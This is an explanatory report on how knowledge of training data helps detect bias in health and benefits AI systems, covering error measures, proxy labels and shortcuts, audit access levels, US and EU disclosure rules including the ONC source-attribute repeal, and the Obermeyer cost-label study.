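# Using Knowledge of Training Data to Detect Bias in AI Systems Before Deployment

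## What bias in an AI system is and how training data cause it

Hospitals use AI systems to read scans and predict which patients will deteriorate, and benefits agencies use them to select claims to investigate. Such a system can work well on average and still fail one group of people more often than another. It may miss a disease more often in women than in men, or wrongly flag claimants from abroad more often than other claimants. The cause is often the training data, the examples from which the system learned. The organisation that builds a system (the developer) usually knows what is in those data, but the hospital or agency that uses it (the deployer) often has to decide whether to use it without that knowledge.

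### How a model learns from labelled examples

*Preventing Bias and Inequities in AI-Enabled Health Tools* (Locke, Parker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rules-based AI tools, which apply clinical guidelines written by people, from machine learning tools, which derive relationships from data. Both kinds can treat groups differently, but only machine learning tools have training data to examine.

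An AI model is trained on past cases. Each case has inputs, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, and a label, which is the recorded answer, such as "has the disease" or "committed fraud". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It produces a guess for each case, and a training program compares the guess with the label and adjusts the numbers to bring the next guess closer. After many rounds, the model reproduces the labels well, whatever they measure. It uses any input that helps, even one that has nothing to do with disease or fraud. The developer keeps some cases out of training and uses them as test data to check how the model performs on new cases.

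Risk scores, image classifiers and language models all learn in roughly this way, but from very different data. A risk score learns from a table with one row per patient or claimant, and the label is usually a later event, such as a hospital admission. An image classifier learns from pictures, with labels taken from doctors' readings or laboratory results. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so the next word serves as the label. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that much of this text comes from the internet. In later stages, the developer trains the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers.

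These differences affect how easily one can find out who is in the data. One can count a table's rows by age and sex, but internet text has no rows of people to count. Even tables have gaps. According to Locke and colleagues, the de-identified health records that developers often use generally lack race and socioeconomic status, because of privacy law or because nobody collected that information.

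### What counts as bias

An AI system is biased when its errors or decisions differ systematically between groups of people in ways that its purpose does not justify. Differences due to chance are not bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, contrasts bias with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. Differences that the system's purpose justifies are not bias either. For example, a model that predicts breast cancer should flag more women than men. A system can be biased even if nobody intended it to be, and US discrimination law similarly covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.

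Official definitions of AI bias differ in scope. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes it in January 2025 draft guidance as a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results because of limits in the training data or wrong assumptions in the learning process. This definition excludes systems that make correct predictions but harm a group when used. The international standards bodies' technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC, 2021) separates the bias a system needs for its task from unwanted bias. A draft European standard, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), covers bias that the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer do not want "according to their specification". Under that wording, a deployer who does not write down which differences are unacceptable has little to test against.

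### Measuring errors

A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Suppose a hospital tests a model that screens for a disease on 1,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B, and a reliable examination afterwards finds the disease in 100 patients from each group.

| | Group A: ill | Group A: healthy | Group B: ill | Group B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 60 true positives | 45 false positives |
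| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 40 false negatives | 855 true negatives |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system finds | 80/100 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the condition whom the system wrongly flags | 90/900 = 10% | 45/900 = 5% |
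| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 80/170 = 47% | 60/105 = 57% |
| Flagged share | Share of all people whom the system flags | 170/1,000 = 17% | 105/1,000 = 10.5% |

The model misses twice as many ill patients in group B as in group A. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the model is right about 890 people in group A and 915 in group B. Positive predictive value is also higher for group B, because the model flags its members less often.

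Which figure matters depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Here they get treatment, so group B is worse off. If the same counts came from a fraud model, group A would be worse off, because 90 of its innocent members would be investigated, compared with 45 in group B.

The measures also require different data. Computing the flagged share requires only the system's decisions and each person's group. The other three also require the true answer for each person, which may become known only years later or never.

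Many systems predict a risk instead of a yes or no. Such a system is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies: of the people assigned a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome. Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk of illness to 200 people in each of two groups, and 40 fall ill in group A but 60 in group B. The score is right for group A but too low for group B, where the observed frequency is 30%. Different measures of bias can give conflicting results. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica objected to racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates, and the developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups.

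### Four ways in which data produce bias

*Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025) cites a count of up to 29 sources of bias between development and deployment. Four matter most when checking the training data.

The data may contain too few examples of a group for the model to learn how the condition looks in its members. For example, a pneumonia model trained on 20,000 chest X-rays, only 150 of them from patients over 85, might miss the disease more often at that age. *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, a published debate from 2025, describes a study of how well AI outlines the heart on MRI scans from UK Biobank, a research database with balanced numbers of men and women but not of racial groups. The score for overlap with the reference outlines was 94% for White people and 86–89% for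 minority ethnic groups, and none of the other characteristics the researchers considered explained the gap.

But headcounts are only a rough guide. Locke and colleagues note that a breast cancer model for both sexes may need a higher proportion of male cases than is found among patients, because the disease is so rare in men. They also note that some tools built on unrepresentative data have worked well across populations. Having few examples of a group is a reason to test the system on that group, though it may still perform well.

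A label may record a proxy, something measured in place of what one wants to know, such as the cost of care in place of illness. The model then learns to predict the proxy. For example, a benefits agency might label a past claim "fraud" whenever an inspector imposed a penalty. If inspectors visited one district three times as often as the others, claims from that district would carry more fraud labels even if people there cheated no more than anyone else. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) cites arrest as a proxy for crime and prescribed pain medication as a proxy for pain.

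Adding more data of the same kind does not fix this fault. Testing can also miss it, because if the test data use the same label, a model that has learned the proxy perfectly will appear to have excellent sensitivity in every group. Inputs can have similar defects. Locke and colleagues mention tools for predicting deterioration in Covid-19 patients that relied on fingertip oxygen sensors, which are less accurate on darker skin.

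A model may also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with it. Suppose one benefits office handled most of the past fraud cases and scanned its files in black and white. A model that reads scanned forms may treat black-and-white pages as a sign of fraud, and will then flag honest claimants in any poor district whose office has an old black-and-white scanner. Medical records contain many such traces of devices, sites and working routines. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that large datasets can preserve these traces and that more powerful models may exploit them more efficiently. The FDA explains that shortcuts are hard to spot because they also yield correct answers on test data that contain the same coincidence.

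The last cause is a difference between the training population and the people the system will serve. For example, a fall-risk score might be developed at a city teaching hospital, where the typical patient is 60 and walks unaided, and then used at rural care homes whose residents are nearly 90. Training data tend to come from few places. Locke and colleagues cite a study in which most papers on health AI tools relied on data from three US states (California, New York and Massachusetts). *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* uses the term "representation bias" for both this problem and the sampling of only part of a population, but the two need different checks. A checker can find a group with too few records by counting within the dataset, but finding a mismatch requires comparing the dataset with the deployer's own patients or claimants.

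Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not safeguard against bias, because a model can often infer them from the other inputs. Locke and colleagues point to machine-learning tools that determined patients' race from image files with no other identifying information.

### Bias from the threshold and from use

Even with sound data, someone has to choose the risk score above which the system flags a patient. In the screening example, a lower threshold would find some of the 40 missed patients in group B but would also send more healthy people for examination. A single threshold can produce different error rates in two groups if their scores are spread differently. Sometimes the deployer chooses the threshold. The FDA draft covers devices that let users set it, and recommends that labelling describe performance at each setting for subgroups (parts of the population whose results are measured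 separately, such as women over 75). A hospital that picks a setting the developer never tested cannot rely on the developer's figures.

Staff can use accurate predictions in ways that harm patients. Locke and colleagues describe tools that predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that clinics can avoid losing income. Schedulers double-booked the slots of patients at high risk of missing them, who were often Black, Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native and who faced obstacles such as unreliable transport. When both patients turned up, staff saw them late or rushed them through. Some of these tools were accurate, so comparing their predictions with attendance would not have revealed the problem. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reframed the task as finding which form of support would best help each patient attend.

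### What different checkers can see

How much of this a checker can find depends on access, and for questions about training data three levels are worth keeping apart.

| Level of access | What the checker has | Who is often in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system's answers to inputs the checker supplies | Outside researchers, journalists, many deployers |
| Outputs and a description of the data | Also the sources, dates, group sizes and origin of the labels | Contracted auditors, regulators, deployers who negotiated for it |
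| The data themselves | Also the training examples and their labels | The developer's own staff, some regulators |

Work at the first level is output testing, also called black-box testing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical deployer, an organisation that runs another company's model, as having logs and prompts but not the training data or the model's weights (its adjustable numbers).

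In that paper, "white-box access" includes the training data. Casper and colleagues use the term for access to the model's internals alone, and call access to data and documentation "outside-the-box" access. A developer who promises white-box access may therefore be offering no data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it exposes no proprietary code or data, works before deployment, and reveals behaviour that definitely belongs to the system. Cen and Alur concede that it cannot establish whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues are more sceptical, because queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out, and the results depend on which inputs the tester thought to try. Knowing about the training data helps an auditor decide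 which biases to look for, for instance when an unrepresentative group of people produced the examples, and the data themselves help the auditor trace a problem to its source.

An auditor who only needs to measure a gap between groups can get much of the necessary information from a system's outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, in which an auditor estimated the difference between two groups' average predictions. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was reasonably large. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

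The form of the outputs an auditor sees also affects how many test cases an audit needs. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access (2026)*, an audit of one model needed 2,349 test cases on average when the auditor saw only decisions, and 708 when the auditor saw the raw scores behind them.

Neither experiment gave the auditor training data, and both examined the size of a gap, not its cause. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the data contain too few examples of a group, developers need to add more, but if the label is flawed, they need a different label. A flawed label can also harm a group without producing a visible gap. Whoever approves a system therefore needs to know which faults each level of access can reveal and which would go unnoticed without the next level.

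## Obtaining a description of the training data

A deployer who cannot inspect the training data can ask for a description instead. A good description shows which groups the developer had few examples of, where the labels came from, and how closely the people in the data resemble the deployer's own patients or claimants. This information need not identify any patient or reveal code, but developers publish little of it. From late December 2026, US law will require them to disclose less of it than it does now. Most deployers will have to ask for it in the contract.

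### Datasheets, model cards and STANDING Together

Researchers have proposed standard formats for describing datasets since 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics. A datasheet for a dataset is a list of questions that the dataset's makers answer in prose: why they built it, what each record represents, how they collected and cleaned the records, and which uses they advise against. One question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and how large each one is.

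*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019), covers the finished model instead. A model card is a short document that states the model's intended use and gives test results for each group and for combinations of groups. When a developer cannot describe the training data fully, Mitchell and colleagues ask for minimum details, such as the distribution of groups. A supplier's model card may therefore contain test results but only one line about the training data.

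The most thorough list for health data is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations, some for people who document datasets and the rest for people who use them. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues drafted the items from a systematic review and a survey, then put them to repeated votes (*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, 2024). The first online round had 194 participants and the second had 106. Then 26 people settled the final wording at a two-day meeting, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay.

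A vote among experts cannot show that well-documented datasets lead to fairer models. Alderman and colleagues offer the items as prompts for inquiry, not as a checklist. They also propose that users treat missing information about a dataset as one of its limitations. If a supplier answers "we did not record that", the deployer knows that nobody has checked the point and can plan its own test.

### Source, dates and exclusions

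The description should start with the event or setting that generated the records, which Alderman and colleagues call the data origin. This might be routine care at a named hospital, a clinical trial, a screening programme or a phone app. They also ask how the local health system is funded and who can use it. People who cannot reach a clinic leave no records there, so a model trained on the clinic's records learns only about people who can. For a fraud model, the deployer needs to know which benefit and region the past cases came from, and how the agency chose which claims to investigate.

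Developers often assemble datasets from older ones. A supplier might name three collections of medical images, two of which took half their images from the same public archive. The training data would then be less varied than the list suggests, and a later test on that archive would not test the system on new patients. It is worth asking the supplier to trace each collection back to the settings where the images were first collected.

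Knowing the first and last dates of the training data lets reviewers check whether practice has changed since then. Training data made up of benefit claims from 2017 to 2019 contains no examples of claims made under rules introduced in 2023. If those rules changed how self-employed people report income, the model may flag their correctly completed new forms as suspicious. A hospital's model can make similar errors after a new laboratory test is introduced or the definition of a disease changes.

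Developers also discard records, so a description should give the number of people from each group who remain after each exclusion. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 patients from group A and 2,000 from group B, and drops everyone without a follow-up visit within a year. If that removes 10% of group A and 45% of group B, then 9,000 and 1,100 remain. Group B's share falls from 17% to 11%, and its remaining members are probably those with the easiest access to care, which nobody could detect from the final headcount. Developers sometimes remove a whole group. Alderman and colleagues mention datasets whose makers removed patients who did not fit a binary gender category.

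### Group sizes and how group membership was recorded

A useful description gives the number of people in each group, the number with the condition, and the numbers for combinations of characteristics. Suppliers are most likely to leave out the number with the condition. If only 40 of the 5,000 women over 75 in a dataset had the condition, the model had only 40 examples from which to learn what the condition looks like in that group, even though the group appears well represented.

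Combinations of characteristics need their own counts because these can't be calculated from the percentages for each characteristic. If half of 10,000 patients are women and a fifth are over 75, the number of women over 75 could be anything from zero to 2,000. Categories such as "other" or "mixed" can also hide small groups. Alderman and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because of the sex imbalance in its training data, a problem a buyer could have anticipated if told the sex ratio.

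The deployer should ask how the developer knew which group each person belonged to. Patients may have stated their own ethnicity, a receptionist may have guessed it, or a program may have inferred it from surnames and postcodes. Errors in these labels usually make gaps between groups look smaller. For example, a model might find 80% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. If one in five of the ill patients recorded under each group really belongs to the other, the measured figures become 76% and 64%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The deployer should also ask how many people have no group recorded, and whether the developer left them out of the group counts.

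### Labels, missing values, sites and overlap

The description should specify who or what produced the labels, what evidence they were based on, and how often two labellers agreed. Alderman and colleagues note that labels can come from experts or from an algorithm, and that some are objective measurements while others are judgments. "Expert-labelled" is too vague, because it could mean that three specialists examined each scan or that a program searched old radiology reports for the word "pneumonia". The deployer also needs the label's exact wording, because "fraud", "penalty imposed" and "overpayment recovered" are different outcomes.

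Missing values can introduce bias when they are more common in one group. Suppose a kidney test is missing for 5% of group A and 30% of group B, and the developer fills each gap with the average result. Group B patients who have kidney disease but were never tested then appear in the training data with average results. So the deployer should ask what share of values is missing in each group for the most important inputs, and how the developer filled the gaps.

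The total number of scans from each site or device is not enough, because it doesn't show how the labels are distributed. If one hospital supplied 4,000 scans, half showing disease, and another supplied 4,000, of which 200 showed disease, a model could do fairly well by recognising the hospital. A table of label counts by site and scanner type would show this imbalance, though not whether the model relied on it.

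The last item is overlap between training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is. A common cause in health records is that each row represents a hospital stay rather than a person. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of stays to training and 20% to testing, a patient with six stays has a 74% chance of appearing in both sets, so the model is tested partly on patients it was trained on. Older and sicker patients have the most stays, so performance is overstated most for the groups about which a deployer might most want reassurance. The supplier should state whether it separated the data by person, by site or by date. Separation by site is the most informative for a hospital that contributed no data.

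Several of these questions do not fit a language model trained on internet text. The deployer can still ask which languages and countries the text came from, how recent the latest text is, and what the developer filtered out. The developer can describe the later training stages more easily because it hired or selected the people who wrote and rated answers. It can say how many there were, where they lived and what instructions they had. If a supplier has adapted a general model using medical notes or benefit decisions, every question above applies to those records.

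A benefits agency often supplies the past cases itself. It can then answer most of the questions from its own files, and the contractor only has to say which cases it dropped, how it filled gaps and how it divided the data.

### What makers of medical devices disclose

When the FDA clears a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for all 691 AI devices cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. It found no demographic characteristics for 95.5% of the devices and no bias assessment for 91.3%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and its figures look much better.

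| Study | Devices | What counted as disclosure | Summaries that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, from 1995 to July 2023 | Demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) |
| Lin and colleagues | The same 691 | Results for at least one subgroup | 60 (8.7%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Race or ethnicity | 26 (15.5%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | The same 168 | Sex | 73 (43.5%) |
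| Almarie and colleagues | The same 168 | Sex, race or ethnicity | 77 (45.8%) |

The figures of 4.5% and 45.8% do not show that disclosure rose tenfold, because the two teams seem to have meant different things by demographics. Lin and colleagues sorted all 31 devices with reported demographics by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so they probably counted a summary only if it gave that share. This would also explain how 49 summaries could report results by sex when only 31 reported demographics. It is fairer to compare the 4.5% with the 15.5% that gave race or ethnicity in 2024. Almarie and colleagues compare that 15.5% with 3.6%, from an earlier review of 692 devices authorised up to 2023.

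The periods differ too. Lin and colleagues pooled 28 years, and reporting was already improving before 2024. Of the devices cleared before 2021, 2.5% had a bias assessment, compared with 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 onwards. The standard for a bias assessment was also easy to meet, since any result given separately for one subgroup was enough. Of the 60 devices that met it, 17 had results by race and ethnicity.

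Neither study measures disclosure of training data, although readers may assume that they do. The earlier review, which produced the 3.6% figure, looked at the patients used to test devices in validation studies. Lin and colleagues refer to a "training sample size" in their abstract, but their results describe study participants, with a median of 300 per device. A buyer who reads a summary giving the racial make-up of 300 test patients may still know nothing about the people whose data trained the model.

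The manufacturer may have figures that the summary omits, and the FDA may have seen them, so asking for them is still worthwhile. Published research is another possible source. Lin and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed article for 39.4% of the devices, but for only 31.9% of those cleared from 2021 onwards. The summaries omitted the number of study sites for 81.6% of devices. Among those that reported it, the median was four, which is few for a product sold across a country.

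### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has compiled since 2023, is the broadest survey of what companies disclose about the large models behind chatbots. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

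The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition had new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, and covered companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. A high score is also little help in judging group composition, because most data indicators concern size, sources, licences and filtering. The most relevant indicator for checking bias was one in the 2023 edition on whether the developer characterised the people who created the data. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would still have to question the developers, but it can use the index to see which is more likely to answer.

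### The US rule on source attributes and its repeal

The United States briefly had a rule that made suppliers describe the training data of many hospital tools. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets certification standards for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but according to ONC figures cited by the California Department of Justice (2026), roughly three in four doctors in office practice use certified products, as do almost all acute care hospitals that the federal government does not run.

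ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 covered "predictive decision support interventions". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these as technology that supports decisions through predictions, classifications or recommendations, based on models that "derive relationships from training or example data". The definition applies at any level of risk, so it covers both a sepsis alert and a score for missed appointments. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2025, according to an ONC timeline (2023).

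From that date, certified software that came with such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the repeal, lists their subjects, including who built and funded the tool, the population it was meant for, its training data, how the developer validated it and how it would be monitored. Several of the attributes in HTI-1 bore directly on bias. They covered the developer's criteria for including or excluding people from the training data, how demographically representative those data were, and how relevant they were to the setting of use. No other US federal rule came as close to covering the questions listed above.

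In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the attributes and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). President Trump had revoked two executive orders on which HTI-1 relied, and a newer order required agencies to remove barriers to AI. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read the attributes, and ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but now saw no sign that the disclosures had improved hospitals' choices. Developers of certified software also objected that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to make the same disclosures. ONC also considered the requirement a burden on innovation.

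The California Department of Justice answered these points in a February 2026 letter. It argued that an executive order does not relieve an agency of the duty to justify a rule. It also cited its inquiry into hospital algorithms, opened in August 2022, in which many hospitals said that they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was unbiased, that they had little insight into how vendors built their models, and that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". The letter also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a body of health systems and technology firms, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The department wrote that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. It added that hospitals have a legal duty to look for discriminatory decision tools and would find this harder without the cards.

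The two sides mostly argued about different facts. ONC argued that nobody had shown the attributes being used, but they had existed for less than a year when it wrote, which left very little time for research to appear. Its account of clinicians' habits came from a trade association of the developers who had to supply the information. California showed that hospitals want and need such information, but not that any hospital had rejected or adjusted a tool because of a source attribute, and much of its evidence predated the attributes. Whether the disclosures would have changed purchasing decisions remains unknown, and the repeal ends the best chance of finding out.

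ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed 14. The rule did remove the source attributes. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers no longer have a duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the headline is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not the cost of the source attributes alone. The text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), lists its aims as a lighter burden, more competition and more choice for providers.

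According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been hospitals' procurement, governance and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but still held that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The commenters' point is strong, because someone choosing a tool reads such a document once, before purchase, so bedside use is a poor measure of its value. Records of hospital committees reading the cards before a purchase would make the point stronger.

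The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026. Until then, a hospital whose record system displays source attributes can save a copy of them for every predictive tool it runs. These copies may be the only description of the training data the hospital ever has, and it can later compare them with what the vendor says about an updated model.

### California's AB 2013 and the EU's training summary

Two newer laws require public statements about training data, but they apply to a different kind of system. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or similar content) offered to the public in the state. A developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website, including their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal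 information or synthetic data. If the data are labelled, the summary must also describe the types of labels. xAI sued to strike down the law at the end of December 2025, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force.

A deployer can use the summaries required by AB 2013 to learn roughly how old the training data are and what kinds of sources the developer used. The developer must disclose whether the data include personal information, but does not have to state the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the data. The law does not cover a model that only produces a sepsis score or a fraud score, because it does not generate content.

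The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers state the types of content, the approximate amount, the latest date of collection and the languages. They also name large public datasets and list the internet domains from which they took the most material, normally the top 10%. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

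The domain list is the most useful part for someone checking a model for bias. If nearly all of a model's health training data came from American sites, a Portuguese hospital has a reason to test the model's advice on medicines and services that differ in Portugal. But the template was designed largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it does not provide counts of people by group. The Act separately entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to information about the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it. A hospital buying a finished product can ask its supplier to pass on this information.

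### What a contract can demand instead

Where no law requires disclosure, the deployer has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 source attributes in the purchase agreement and again at every model update. HTI-1's list is still convenient to copy into an annex, even though the rule will no longer bind anyone. Public bodies in Europe can also start with the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, which follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data.

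A buyer might ask for terms along these lines, which its lawyers would have to adapt:

| Subject | Sample term, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Description | The supplier delivers written answers to every question in the annex before the buyer begins testing, and writes "not recorded" where it has no answer. |
| Group counts | For training and test data separately, the supplier gives the number of people, of positive cases and of exclusions by age band and sex, by ethnicity where recorded, and for combinations that the buyer names. |
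| Labels | The supplier states the exact definition of the label, who or what assigned it, and any measure of agreement between labellers. |
| Overlap | The supplier confirms that nobody appears in both training and test data, or reports how many people do. |
| Bought-in components | The supplier passes on the descriptions it received from its own suppliers, and names every component for which it has none. |
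| Updates | The supplier sends a revised description at least 60 days before a retrained model goes live, and the buyer may keep the old version while it tests the new one. |
| Inspection | An independent auditor, bound to confidentiality, may check the description against the data on the supplier's premises. |
| Remedy | If a statement proves materially false, the buyer may stop using the system, recover its fees and end the contract. |

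The terms on inspection and remedy matter because a description is only the supplier's claim about the data. The California Department of Justice's letter on the source attributes mentioned a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims to providers about its products. An auditor can catch some of the most consequential errors without rechecking everything, by recomputing the group counts from the raw table and searching for patients who appear in both the training and test data. This may take only a few days if the records are in order.

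Suppliers will object to some requests, sometimes with good reason. Very small counts can identify patients, so a buyer can accept "fewer than ten" in place of an exact number. A data licence may bar a supplier from naming the source, but the supplier can usually still give the country, the type of institution and the years. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for withholding a figure such as the number of women over 75, because a competitor could do little with it. If the supplier has never counted patients by group, it can often do so before signing the contract, at least for age and sex.

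A small clinic or council has less bargaining power than a national health service, and a supplier may decline to change its standard contract. Several buyers can send the same annex, so that the supplier only has to prepare one set of answers. According to the California letter, the Coalition for Health AI had put its own version of the model card to use in 36 health systems, and it is easier to get suppliers to fill in a form they already know. If the supplier still refuses, the buyer should record which questions went unanswered, because they determine how much testing the buyer will have to do itself.

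## Checking what the training labels measure

A buyer with a good description of the training data knows what the label is and who assigned it. The next check is whether the label measures what the buyer wants to know, and does so equally well in every group. A model can predict its label accurately for everyone and still be biased, because the same label can correspond to different amounts of illness or need in different groups.

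### How an accurate model can be biased

The problem arises when two things affect the label:

need → label ← group

When healthcare costs are the training label, a patient's group affects the label through access to care. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2020 *Nature* comment on this case by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus write that if nobody has measured access to care, a modeller has to work out how ethnicity affects access and how access affects costs.

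Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor:

- cost in group A = $2,000 × number of illnesses
- cost in group B = $1,500 × number of illnesses

A group A patient with three illnesses and a group B patient with four each cost $6,000 to treat. A model that predicts $6,000 for both is correct about cost but gives the sicker patient no extra priority. The model is calibrated for cost, its training label, because patients with the same score have the same average cost in both groups. But group B patients are sicker than group A patients with the same score, so the model is not calibrated for need.

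*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) defines label bias as any statistical dependence of the label on the group. Real need can also differ between groups, so a checker needs a narrower test of whether the label differs between groups among people with the same need.

### The care-management algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

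The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

The researchers linked the scores to health records and compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

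To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available in advance, so a better model would probably raise the share by less.

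The cause was the label the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was total medical spending. The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including transport problems, discrimination by doctors and mistrust, but did not measure how much each contributed.

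Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). Comparing average costs alone would not have revealed this problem, and might have suggested that the label favoured Black patients.

The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients kept out of training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

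| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to health nearly doubled the Black share, but the model then captured less of the total spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for a programme with that aim. They add that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase some other spending, such as primary care.

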